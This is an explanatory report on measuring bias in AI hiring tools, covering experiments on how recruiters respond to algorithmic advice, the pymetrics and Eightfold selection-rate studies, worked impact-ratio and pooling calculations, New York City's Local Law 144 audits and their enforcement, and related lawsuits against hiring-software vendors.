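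In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) studied employment records and job applications from a large food retailer in Sweden that was moving from traditional to algorithmic recruitment. Diversity fell, although the company had hoped to increase it. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute the fall mainly to how managers interacted with the algorithm, not to bias in the algorithm.

Bursell explained how this happened in an interview for Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. Applicants completed a questionnaire, a personality test and sometimes a problem-solving test. The software then gave managers a list of qualified candidates. People with non-European-sounding names had test results as good as other applicants' and appeared on the list in proportion to their numbers, but managers rejected them disproportionately. Managers did not disproportionately reject women on the list.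 They had chosen a more diverse group when they ran the whole process themselves.

An output-level audit of that list would have found nothing wrong. The study doesn't establish why managers behaved differently with the list, though Bursell suggests that they may have had their own ways of creating diversity under the old process. The company did not assign the two processes at random, so other changes during the transition could have contributed to the difference.

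People sometimes react against a tool's recommendations. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* reports a German experiment in which participants were less likely to choose a foreign-race candidate if the AI recommended that person. The researchers suspect algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust advice because it comes from a machine. Participants who saw no recommendations chose many foreign-race candidates, so there was little discrimination for the tool to correct.

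Noticing bias in AI advice seems to help people resist it. Wilson and colleagues describe *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in which 260 people received advice biased towards German or Turkish candidates and relied on it less when they noticed the bias. Explanations are less promising. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports that they did not reduce the harm from wrong advice in a personnel selection task.

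A survey of recruiters' trust in algorithms can't replace a test of their decisions. Recruiters often say they trust people more than algorithms, and the 135 professionals in *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm* (2020) preferred a colleague's recommendation. But in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, recruiters who said they trusted a human expert more still relied on inconsistent algorithmic advice.

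### Advice that may reduce human bias

Biased advice can sway people who would otherwise have chosen fairly, but fair advice might also reduce human bias. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested this with a real vacancy for a web developer. They hired 507 technology workers, 84% of whom had experience of hiring decisions, and told them truthfully that their ratings would help decide who advanced.

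Each evaluator rated two male and two female applicants on a scale from 0 to 100. One randomly chosen group of evaluators saw the applicants' first names, another saw the names and a score from a commercial AI tool, and a third saw neither. The AI scores did not differ significantly by gender.

With names but no AI scores, men averaged 74.5 and women 71.6. Without names the gap disappeared, which suggests that it came from knowing the applicants' gender. With names and AI scores, the gap was 1.1 points and no longer significant.

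The evidence that the scores removed the bias is weaker than the paper's summary implies. The gap was significant in one group and not in the other, but that does not prove that the two gaps differ. When Avery and colleagues compared the gaps directly, the difference was significant only near the top of the ratings, at the 90th percentile, which is where it matters most for a shortlist.

Seeing the AI's scores lowered evaluators' ratings. The AI's average score was 31, and evaluators who saw the scores gave an average rating of 56, compared with 73 from those who saw only names. But just 8% of the ratings from evaluators who saw the scores were within 5 points of the AI's. They treated the score as one piece of evidence and deferred to it much less than people did in the experiment with tied candidates.

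*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, to analyse 58,765 searches for candidates that recruiters made in their work between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a recommender system suggested 100 candidates from the CV database. The recruiter could look through this list before searching the database, or skip it.

Women's impact ratio was measured against everyone available in the database. When recruiters examined the AI's list, the ratio was 0.71 for its top candidates, counting only as many as the recruiter eventually contacted. It was 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from the list, 0.88 for those they then found themselves, and 0.85 for the two groups combined. When recruiters skipped the list, the ratio was 0.81.

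The comparison between 0.85 and 0.81 is less reliable because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is better evidence of correction because both figures come from the same jobs. Even so, the ratios compare recruiters' choices with the whole database, not with the people qualified for each job, so a higher ratio isn't necessarily fairer. Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, so they could only have corrected for what they found in the rest of the CV.

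### Fair rankings and unfair shortlists

A recruiting assistant may rank candidates without giving explicit advice. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked 142 online participants to choose one or three people from lists of 10 or 20. The researchers ordered each list by candidates' suitability, or moved either European or non-European candidates towards the top.

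They measured the difference between the two groups' shortlisting rates as a share of the higher rate. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the impact ratio. The ratio for non-Europeans was 0.78 with lists that promoted Europeans and 0.88 with lists ordered by suitability. When lists promoted non-Europeans just as strongly as others had promoted Europeans, the ratio was 0.99, meaning that the two groups' rates were almost equal and non-Europeans had no advantage.

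Lists promoting Europeans lowered the ratio to 0.59 where participants relied most on position, but the order made no significant difference where they relied on it least. An auditor therefore can't work out who will reach the shortlist from list positions alone.

Non-European candidates were about as likely to be shortlisted as Europeans when only their names differed (18% compared with 17%). Those who also had foreign employers and degrees, and described their experience in less common terms, had a 12% chance. Raters who could not see names or organisations also scored this group slightly lower, so the unusual wording probably explains part of the gap.

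### Combining the output with the recruiter's response

These studies measure how people respond to an output. To find the effect on hiring, an auditor has to combine that response with how often each group receives the output:

selection rate of a group = sum over all types of output of (chance that the group gets this output × chance that a recruiter selects after reading it)

Suppose a tool describes 80% of women and 20% of men as "supportive", and everyone else as "decisive". Recruiters interview 30% of the candidates described as supportive and 50% of those described as decisive, whatever their sex.

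- Women: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 34%
- Men: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 46%

The impact ratio is 0.34 / 0.46 = 0.74. If both words score as equally positive, a sentiment audit will show no difference between men and women.

An audit that counts words can measure the difference in wording but not its effect on interviews. When recruiters respond to a word the same way for both sexes, the gap in interview rates is the difference in wording multiplied by the difference in response, or 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 (12 percentage points). If recruiters interviewed 35% of the "supportive" candidates, the ratio of interview rates would be 0.81 and the tool would pass the four-fifths rule without any change to its text. If they treated the two words alike, there would be no gap.

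Recruiters may also respond differently to the same output, as the Swedish managers did. Suppose a tool shortlists half of the applicants with European names and half of the others, and recruiters then interview 40% of the first shortlisted group and 28% of the second. The tool's impact ratio is 1, but the interview rates among all applicants are 20% and 14%, a ratio of 0.70.

Studies have not yet measured how recruiters respond to written summaries. Nghiem and colleagues came close in 2026 by passing summaries to a second reader, but both of their readers were language models. They say that a meaningful check would need human-resources professionals.

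### Trials of the whole workflow

An employer can't measure how the word "supportive" affects interview decisions just by looking up how often its recruiters interviewed candidates described that way, because those candidates may have had weaker résumés. The auditor needs to prepare two summaries of the same candidate that differ only in that word, and randomly assign each recruiter one of them. If the true interview rates for the two versions are 30% and 50%, about 90 readings of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor should also vary the candidate's name separately, because recruiters may react differently to a "decisive" woman and a "decisive" man.

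Old applications are the safest material for this test. With live ones, the employer might knowingly give some applicants the summary that hurts them.

The auditor should also log which résumés recruiters open. At Jobindex, recruiters saw an average of 106 candidates per job in the search results, clicked on 24 for more detail and contacted 23. They could contact a candidate without opening the full profile. If recruiters open the résumés of most "decisive" candidates and few "supportive" ones, the summaries are affecting who gets a second look.

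Logs can't show whether reading a résumé would have changed a recruiter's decision, because recruiters tend to open the résumés of candidates who already interest them. Giving a random half of recruiters the full résumé would test this, and Fabris and colleagues tried something similar. When participants could see full profiles without clicking, the share of shortlisted candidates who came from the bottom half of the list rose from 22% to 27%.

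Testing the wording doesn't show whether women would do better without the tool. To find out, the employer has to randomly assign some vacancies to recruiters who use the tool and others to recruiters who don't, then compare women's interview rates between the two groups of vacancies. This comparison covers everything the tool changes, including which applicants recruiters notice. It also accounts for the biases recruiters have without the tool, which comparing the tool's results with perfect equality would ignore.

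Researchers have run trials of this kind to measure hiring quality. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. A fairness trial would also compare results across demographic groups.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To detect a fall in women's interview rate from 40% to 34%, the employer would need about 1,000 women assessed with the tool and 1,000 assessed without it. To detect a 6-percentage-point change in the gap between women and men, it would need about 2,000 of each sex in each group. Decisions by the same recruiter also tend to resemble one another, so a few recruiters making thousands of decisions would not be enough.

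A trial should last longer than an afternoon, because recruiters may change how they use a tool over time. At Jobindex, women's impact ratio among the people contacted rose over 27 months in the jobs where recruiters examined the AI's list, although the company never retrained the model. The researchers' best guess is that recruiters gradually learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort when AI advice is better, by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varying the quality of the advice. According to Kaya and Bogers, experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

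## Selection records from deployed tools

A trial has to be set up in advance, but a vendor whose tool is already in use has a record of every applicant the tool scored and whether it recommended them. If the applicants' sex and race are also on file, an auditor can calculate selection rates by sex and race for real applicants.

Vendors rarely show outsiders these records. The main exception is pymetrics, which gave Bommasani and colleagues data on 4,197,168 applications. About 3.4 million people submitted them to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, the company could make the researchers remove confidential information from their paper, but it could not veto their findings. The agreement barred the researchers from sharing the data, so others can't easily check the results.

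These models scored game play and were not language models, so an employer can't use the size of the gaps to predict what a recruiting assistant would do. The lessons about how to count still apply, because any tool that sorts applicants for many jobs and employers raises the same counting problems.

### A pass overall and failures in particular positions

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic, 53.3% from Asian and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then tested each position separately.

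| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

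In the positions with adverse impact, Black applicants' recommendation rate was on average 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group. For Asian applicants, the average difference was 25 points. These averages come from dividing the last row by the third.

Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but that figure is the share of their applications. Nearly 31% of Black applicants applied to such positions.

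Few positions showed adverse impact against other groups: six against Hispanic applicants, four against White applicants, 17 against women and one against men. When the researchers combined race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Some of that increase is probably an artifact, because comparing more groups makes it more likely that the group with the highest selection rate leads by chance, which lowers the other groups' ratios.

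### Correcting for hundreds of tests

With hundreds of positions to test, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the proportion of false alarms among the significant results.

1. For each position, calculate a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. With m tests, compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/m, the next with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on.
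4. Find the last p-value that is no higher than its limit. That result and all those before it are significant.

Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 respectively, so the first three are significant. Without a correction, the fourth would also be significant. The stricter Bonferroni correction would apply the 0.01 limit to all five and keep only the first.

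Whether to apply a correction makes a large difference. Without one, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 8.5% against Asian applicants. The researchers note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate particular employers.

The tests covered only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, which left out about half of the 1,746. Small positions that met this minimum could still fail only if the gap between groups was very large. Even with 30 applicants in each of two groups, if 18 from one group advance, the difference is statistically significant only when 10 or fewer advance from the other, a ratio of at most 0.56, which is well below the four-fifths threshold.

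### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.33 |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both | 220 of 400 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.00 |

The totals are equal, but the tool fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs. The ratio is 0.6 for Black applicants in finance and 0.75 for White applicants in the warehouse. The higher selection rate for Black applicants in the warehouse does not help a Black accountant whom the tool rejected.

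Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, uses a similar illustration. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, called it "roughly the pattern we found" in an interview for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026). But only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions can't explain much of the masking.

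Dilution probably explains more. Suppose a tool screens applicants for ten equally large positions. For nine of them it recommends half of each group, and for the tenth it recommends 50% of White and 30% of Black applicants. The ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 0.60 for the tenth position but 0.96 when all ten are pooled.

The groups may also apply to different jobs, which can distort pooled rates. Suppose a tool recommends 72% of 300 Black applicants and 80% of 100 White applicants for one position, and 30% of 100 Black applicants and 40% of 300 White applicants for a more selective one. Black applicants have a lower recommendation rate for each position, yet their pooled rate is 61.5%, compared with 50% for White applicants. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The pymetrics records may contain a milder version, because the average ratio for Black applicants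 across positions was 0.84, lower than the 0.90 from the pooled rates. Chance variation in positions with few applicants could also explain some of that difference.

Grouping positions by occupation can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. In management jobs, the ratio for Black applicants averaged 0.87, but nearly 15% of the positions showed adverse impact against them.

A newer audit of the same product line also pools its data, which New York City's rules appear to allow. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* reports that in 2024 Black applicants had the highest recommendation rate of any group large enough to compare, at 59.0%, and that no reported race ratio was below 0.91. We can't tell from the published figures whether the models have improved since 2022 or pooling is still hiding gaps.

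### Applicants with no recorded race

About 62% of the applicants in the data had not identified themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, mostly because their race was missing. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about their race. In the 2024 audit, race was unknown for about two-thirds of applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they could not count people of unknown race or test positions where too few applicants had stated their race. They probably did undercount the people affected, but missing data can distort an impact ratio in either direction. Suppose a tool recommends 100 of 200 Black applicants and 100 of 200 White applicants, and 100 applicants in each group state their race. If the tool recommended 35 of those 100 Black applicants and 50 of those 100 White applicants, the measured ratio is 0.70 and the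 gap is statistically significant, even though the true ratio is 1. A different pattern of non-response could hide a real gap.

Government data can't make up for missing selection records. Companies with at least 100 employees file annual EEO-1 reports on the demographics of their staff, but these don't cover applicants. The EEOC (2026) has proposed a rule that would end these reports.

The missing data also affect what the results mean legally. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The researchers applied an American standard to positions around the world, so a position that fails that standard may not be subject to American law.

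### Rejected by every employer

Records that track applicants across employers can also show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues call it "systemic rejection" when the software marks a person "do not recommend" for every position they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

To judge whether those rates are high, the researchers calculated what would happen if each decision were independent of the others. If an applicant's k positions recommend shares s₁, s₂, … sₖ of their applicants, then:

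chance of no recommendation = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

As a rough guide, if every position marked down the average 41.8% of applicants, the chance of being marked down every time would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%, for four applications and about 0.02% for ten. The observed rates were much higher. The 4% figure represents only about 20 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, but the excess appeared at every number of applications.

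One reason is that pymetrics stored applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications. Different models often gave similar weight to the same results. Also, 42 models served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers that shared a model could get an identical score from both, though few applicants did.

The researchers ran the same calculation on the 83,000 applications in the 2022 field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, and found rejection rates close to those expected from independent decisions. They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be a feature of centralised screening. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed their fictional résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in how appealing they are, and a weak applicant can expect repeated rejection even from employers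 that decide independently.

Suppose half of all applicants have a 70% chance of rejection at any employer, and the other half have a 14% chance. The average is 42%, close to the pymetrics figure. Even if every employer decides independently, about 12% of people who apply to four will be rejected by all of them, compared with 3% if everyone had the average chance. Differences between applicants could therefore produce an excess as large as the one observed. The records can't separate this explanation from the effect of a shared vendor, because they contain no independent measure of applicants' quality.

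The researchers could also find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, which is impossible with human recruiters. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models and got results for 939 people. No one was rejected by every model, and the least successful person got 52 recommendations. The researchers then simulated applications to a more realistic set of jobs, those that shared applicants with the jobs each person had actually applied to. A person would need to apply to 25 of these positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

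Recruiting assistants built on the same language model might also reject the same people, but employers use different prompts and job postings, and these records can't show how much those differences would matter.

### Eightfold's comparison with language models

Anzenberg and colleagues, who all work for Match Score's vendor, Eightfold, tested Match Score and nine language models on the same set of about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Software removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés before any model scored them. For each model, the researchers counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above that model's median.

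The table shows the lowest impact ratio for any group, for Match Score and four of the language models.

| Model | Sex | Race | Race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| o3-mini | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |

Eight of the nine language models had selection-rate ratios below four-fifths on race. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares Native American and Alaska Native candidates (59.3% selected) with Asian candidates (76.6%). Its ratio for Black and White candidates was 0.96, with 65.9% and 68.5% selected. The 0.774 has a margin of error of 0.071, so the true ratio could be above four-fifths.

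The median cut-off makes every model, including Match Score, look fairer because it selected more than half of the candidates, and at such high selection rates a gap of a few points barely lowers the ratio. The study also pools jobs from many industries, which could hide failures in particular positions, as the pymetrics totals did. The comparison was uneven because Eightfold had trained Match Score on hiring data, while the language models, all now superseded, received only a general prompt.

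The study's most useful feature for an auditor is that the résumés contained no names. The gaps must therefore have come from the rest of the text, through proxies or qualifications, or from chance. In the bare-prompt test by Karvonen and Marks, GPT-4o slightly favoured Black-coded names, while here it selected Black candidates slightly less often than White ones. The two results don't conflict, since only this study includes real differences between applicants.

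### Why a gap in the records doesn't identify its cause

Unlike any laboratory test, selection records can show how many real applicants a tool rejected, for which jobs, and whether it repeatedly rejected the same people. A name-swap test of the pymetrics games would have been meaningless because the models did not use applicants' names.

But a selection rate depends on who applies as well as on how the tool treats them. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants for a finance job. The employer then recruits at historically Black colleges and attracts another 100 Black applicants, many of them with less experience, of whom 10 advance. The tool has now advanced 60 of 200 Black applicants, or 30%. The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.6, even though the tool hasn't changed and more Black applicants are advancing.

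The ratio would also be 0.6 if the tool penalised an irrelevant trait that was more common among Black applicants. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and she notes that risk may look very different to someone living at the poverty line. She also suspects that the employees used to train the models were not very diverse. But she says the paper contains no causal evidence, and her co-author Dan Jurafsky told Stanford University that they don't know what is causing the disparities.

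Stanford HAI goes too far when it says that the tools "increase racial bias", because the study does not compare the tools' selections with those the same employers would have made without them. The records also do not show whom employers interviewed or how each employer used the scores. Some employers divided applicants into three or five tiers instead of two, and the gaps at a higher tier could be larger or smaller.

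An auditor can use a failing position to decide where to look. For a recruiting assistant, the auditor could then test name swaps and edited proxies on the real applications for that job. Bana also advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants past the first stage, because the work is probably changing faster than the algorithm.

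## Audits required by law and what falls outside them

Pymetrics opened its selection records voluntarily, but since July 2023 New York City has required some employers to publish figures from theirs. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from screening applicants with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

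### What the auditor has to calculate

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate selection rates and impact ratios when a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes. They do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

When a tool gives scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group score above the median for the whole sample. This suits an employer that advances about half of its applicants, but it can mislead when the employer is more selective. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 of them are men, then 13% of the men and 7% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.54.

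The auditor can pool records from many employers that use the same tool, even if they were filling different jobs, but pooling can hide a gap in a particular position. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the city has set no standard for that data.

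Applicants whose sex or race is unknown don't count towards the ratios. The auditor must report how many there are but may not infer the missing information. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and selection rate. Because this threshold is a share of the data, an auditor reviewing a million applicants could omit the ratio for a group of 19,000, which is more than enough for a reliable estimate. Yet a sample audit in the rules, with only 168 applicants, includes ratios for groups of four.

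The tool in that sample audit scores applicants for "culture fit", and white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, because the local law does not require it to act on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Whether a written summary counts

The law covers only tools that produce "simplified output". The rules define this as a prediction or classification, which may take the form of a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. They exclude tools that translate or transcribe existing text. Neither the rules nor the city's published FAQ mentions summaries.

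Suppose a summary says the accountant "has run the month-end close for nine years and is a strong fit for the role". The first half restates her résumé, and an employer could argue that this is closer to transcription than to prediction, although a summary, unlike a transcript, leaves things out. The law seems to cover the second half, because the rules list "an assessment of a candidate's fit" as an example of a prediction. Calling her "decisive" might count too, since the rules treat assigning a trait to a candidate as a kind of tag. On this reading, the law probably covers a summary that includes a verdict but not a purely factual one, though the city or a court could read the text differently.

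Even if the law covers the summary, the required calculation would miss most of what matters. An auditor could treat "strong fit" as a classification and count how often the tool gives it to women and men, but that count would not show whether the tool left out women's licences or opened with their career gaps. A vendor might also drop the fit sentence to stay outside the law. That could make summaries more consistent, since the fit sentence varied more than the factual sentences in tests by Nghiem and colleagues, but nobody would have to audit the remaining text.

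Searches can fall outside the law as well. The city defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so an employer needs no audit to scan a résumé bank or decide whom to invite to apply. If the search tool ranks the accountant too low for the recruiter to contact her, she may never learn that the job existed. *AgentFairBench* also notes that current audits don't check whether tools that can ask candidates for more evidence ask some groups more often than others.

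### How employers can decide that they are exempt

A tool that produces a score is still exempt unless it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the rules, it does so only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

The law would apply if the accounting firm gave the tool's score a weight of 36%, experience 34% and a skills test 30%. If the firm swapped the weights for the score and experience, the law would no longer apply, though few decisions would change.

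When nobody has written down weights, the answer depends on how recruiters describe their own decisions. Their descriptions are weak evidence, because AI advice can sway people who call it unimportant, as the experiment with five résumés and three interviews showed. An employer could sincerely but wrongly believe that its recruiters treat a score as one factor among many.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how easily a job seeker could find the required documents. In late 2023, 155 students searched for material from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

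The others did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results. A low ratio could help someone sue them, while the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, reports that several auditors said clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Published results may therefore look better than results across all the tools employers use, though nobody has enough unpublished audits to measure the difference.

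### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of the low ratios were for race, or for race and sex combined. Wright and colleagues had found nine low ratios out of 386, or 2.3%. The two percentages differ partly because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios, and a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, 37% of audits would have at least one low ratio. The later collection was also larger.

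Many audits gave little information about the tool in use. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and in 86% they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. Sixteen percent of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores will produce nearly equal rates across groups in a large enough sample, regardless of how the real tool scores applicants.

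Missing demographic data affected 83% of the audits. To see how much it could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have if everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to it:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

In another sample audit in the city's rules, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants. The sex or race of 250 people was unknown.

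| Assumption about the 250 people | Black selection rate | Ratio to the White rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| All Black, none selected | 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All Black, all selected | 65.6% | 1.27 |

Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. This assumption is more realistic, but the result is still a worst case for each group, not an estimate of how many tools fail.

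### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, reported that the city's system for enforcing the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

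Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They add that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore suggests that the city was too lenient with companies that had published something, but it does not show how many others should have published an audit and did not.

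The city relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Better call handling would help only partly, because applicants who don't know that a tool scored them can't complain about it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations in the Comptroller's report. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these bias audits and could gain business from stricter enforcement.

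Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that New York City had brought no enforcement actions under its AI hiring law by September 2024. The Comptroller's report described enforcement actions as rare and short on detail. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) still described tighter enforcement as a possibility if the city followed the recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

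### Rules elsewhere

Most other jurisdictions have not copied the requirement to publish a ratio. In Illinois, amendments to the state's Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. They forbid employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and they ban using zip codes as a proxy for one. They also require employers to disclose their use of AI, but the Washington Legal Foundation reports that, as of June, the state had postponed its detailed rules on these notices.

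Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices instead of mandatory audits, but it covers any technology that processes personal data and whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. A written summary could meet that definition even if it contains no score or verdict. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test even though no rule prescribes a method.

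California's privacy agency has adopted regulations on automated decision-making. Yashwant and colleagues give the date for compliance as January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and requires the provider to examine its training data for possible biases. For a tool built on past employees, that could include checking who is in the success profile. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts some software that only prepares material for a human assessment, unless it profiles people. A summary that evaluates an applicant's experience and fit looks much like profiling, even if a vendor describes it as preparation.

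American federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 required agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the federal moves against the Uniform Guidelines followed in 2026. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and New York City's audits don't depend on the Guidelines because the city's rules contain their own formula. But Local Law 144 takes its sex and race categories from the federal EEO-1 report, which the EEOC has proposed to end. If the EEOC ends the report, the city may have to write its own list of categories.

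### What a lawsuit can obtain

Lawsuits can address kinds of discrimination that the city's audits don't cover. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large vendor of human-resources software, in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Mobley claims that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. A New York audit would cover race but not age or disability.

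The court has also ordered disclosures that New York City does not require. In May 2025, it allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together, and two months later it told Workday to identify the customers that had switched on AI features from its HiredScore product. The city keeps no list of employers that use such tools. Plaintiffs can also request internal documents, selection records for particular jobs and testimony about how employers used the scores. But a judge can restrict these requests or keep the answers confidential, so the public may learn much less than the parties do.

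Lawsuits are also slow. In June 2026, three years after Mobley sued, a federal judge ruled that Workday must face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge allowed the claims because Workday is headquartered in the state. The ruling determined which claims could go ahead, not whether the software discriminated.

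*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns the information a vendor holds about each person. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, the central question is whether AI scoring tools fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that gives people rights to see and dispute reports that companies compile about them. Mills listed the case among those still testing vendors' liability on October 1. An audit shows how women scored as a group, but not what score the accountant received or whether the software misread her three-year gap. If the plaintiffs' theory succeeds, applicants like her could find out and ask for a correction. They would still need other people's scores to show that the tool treated women worse than men.

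### The case for a simple audit

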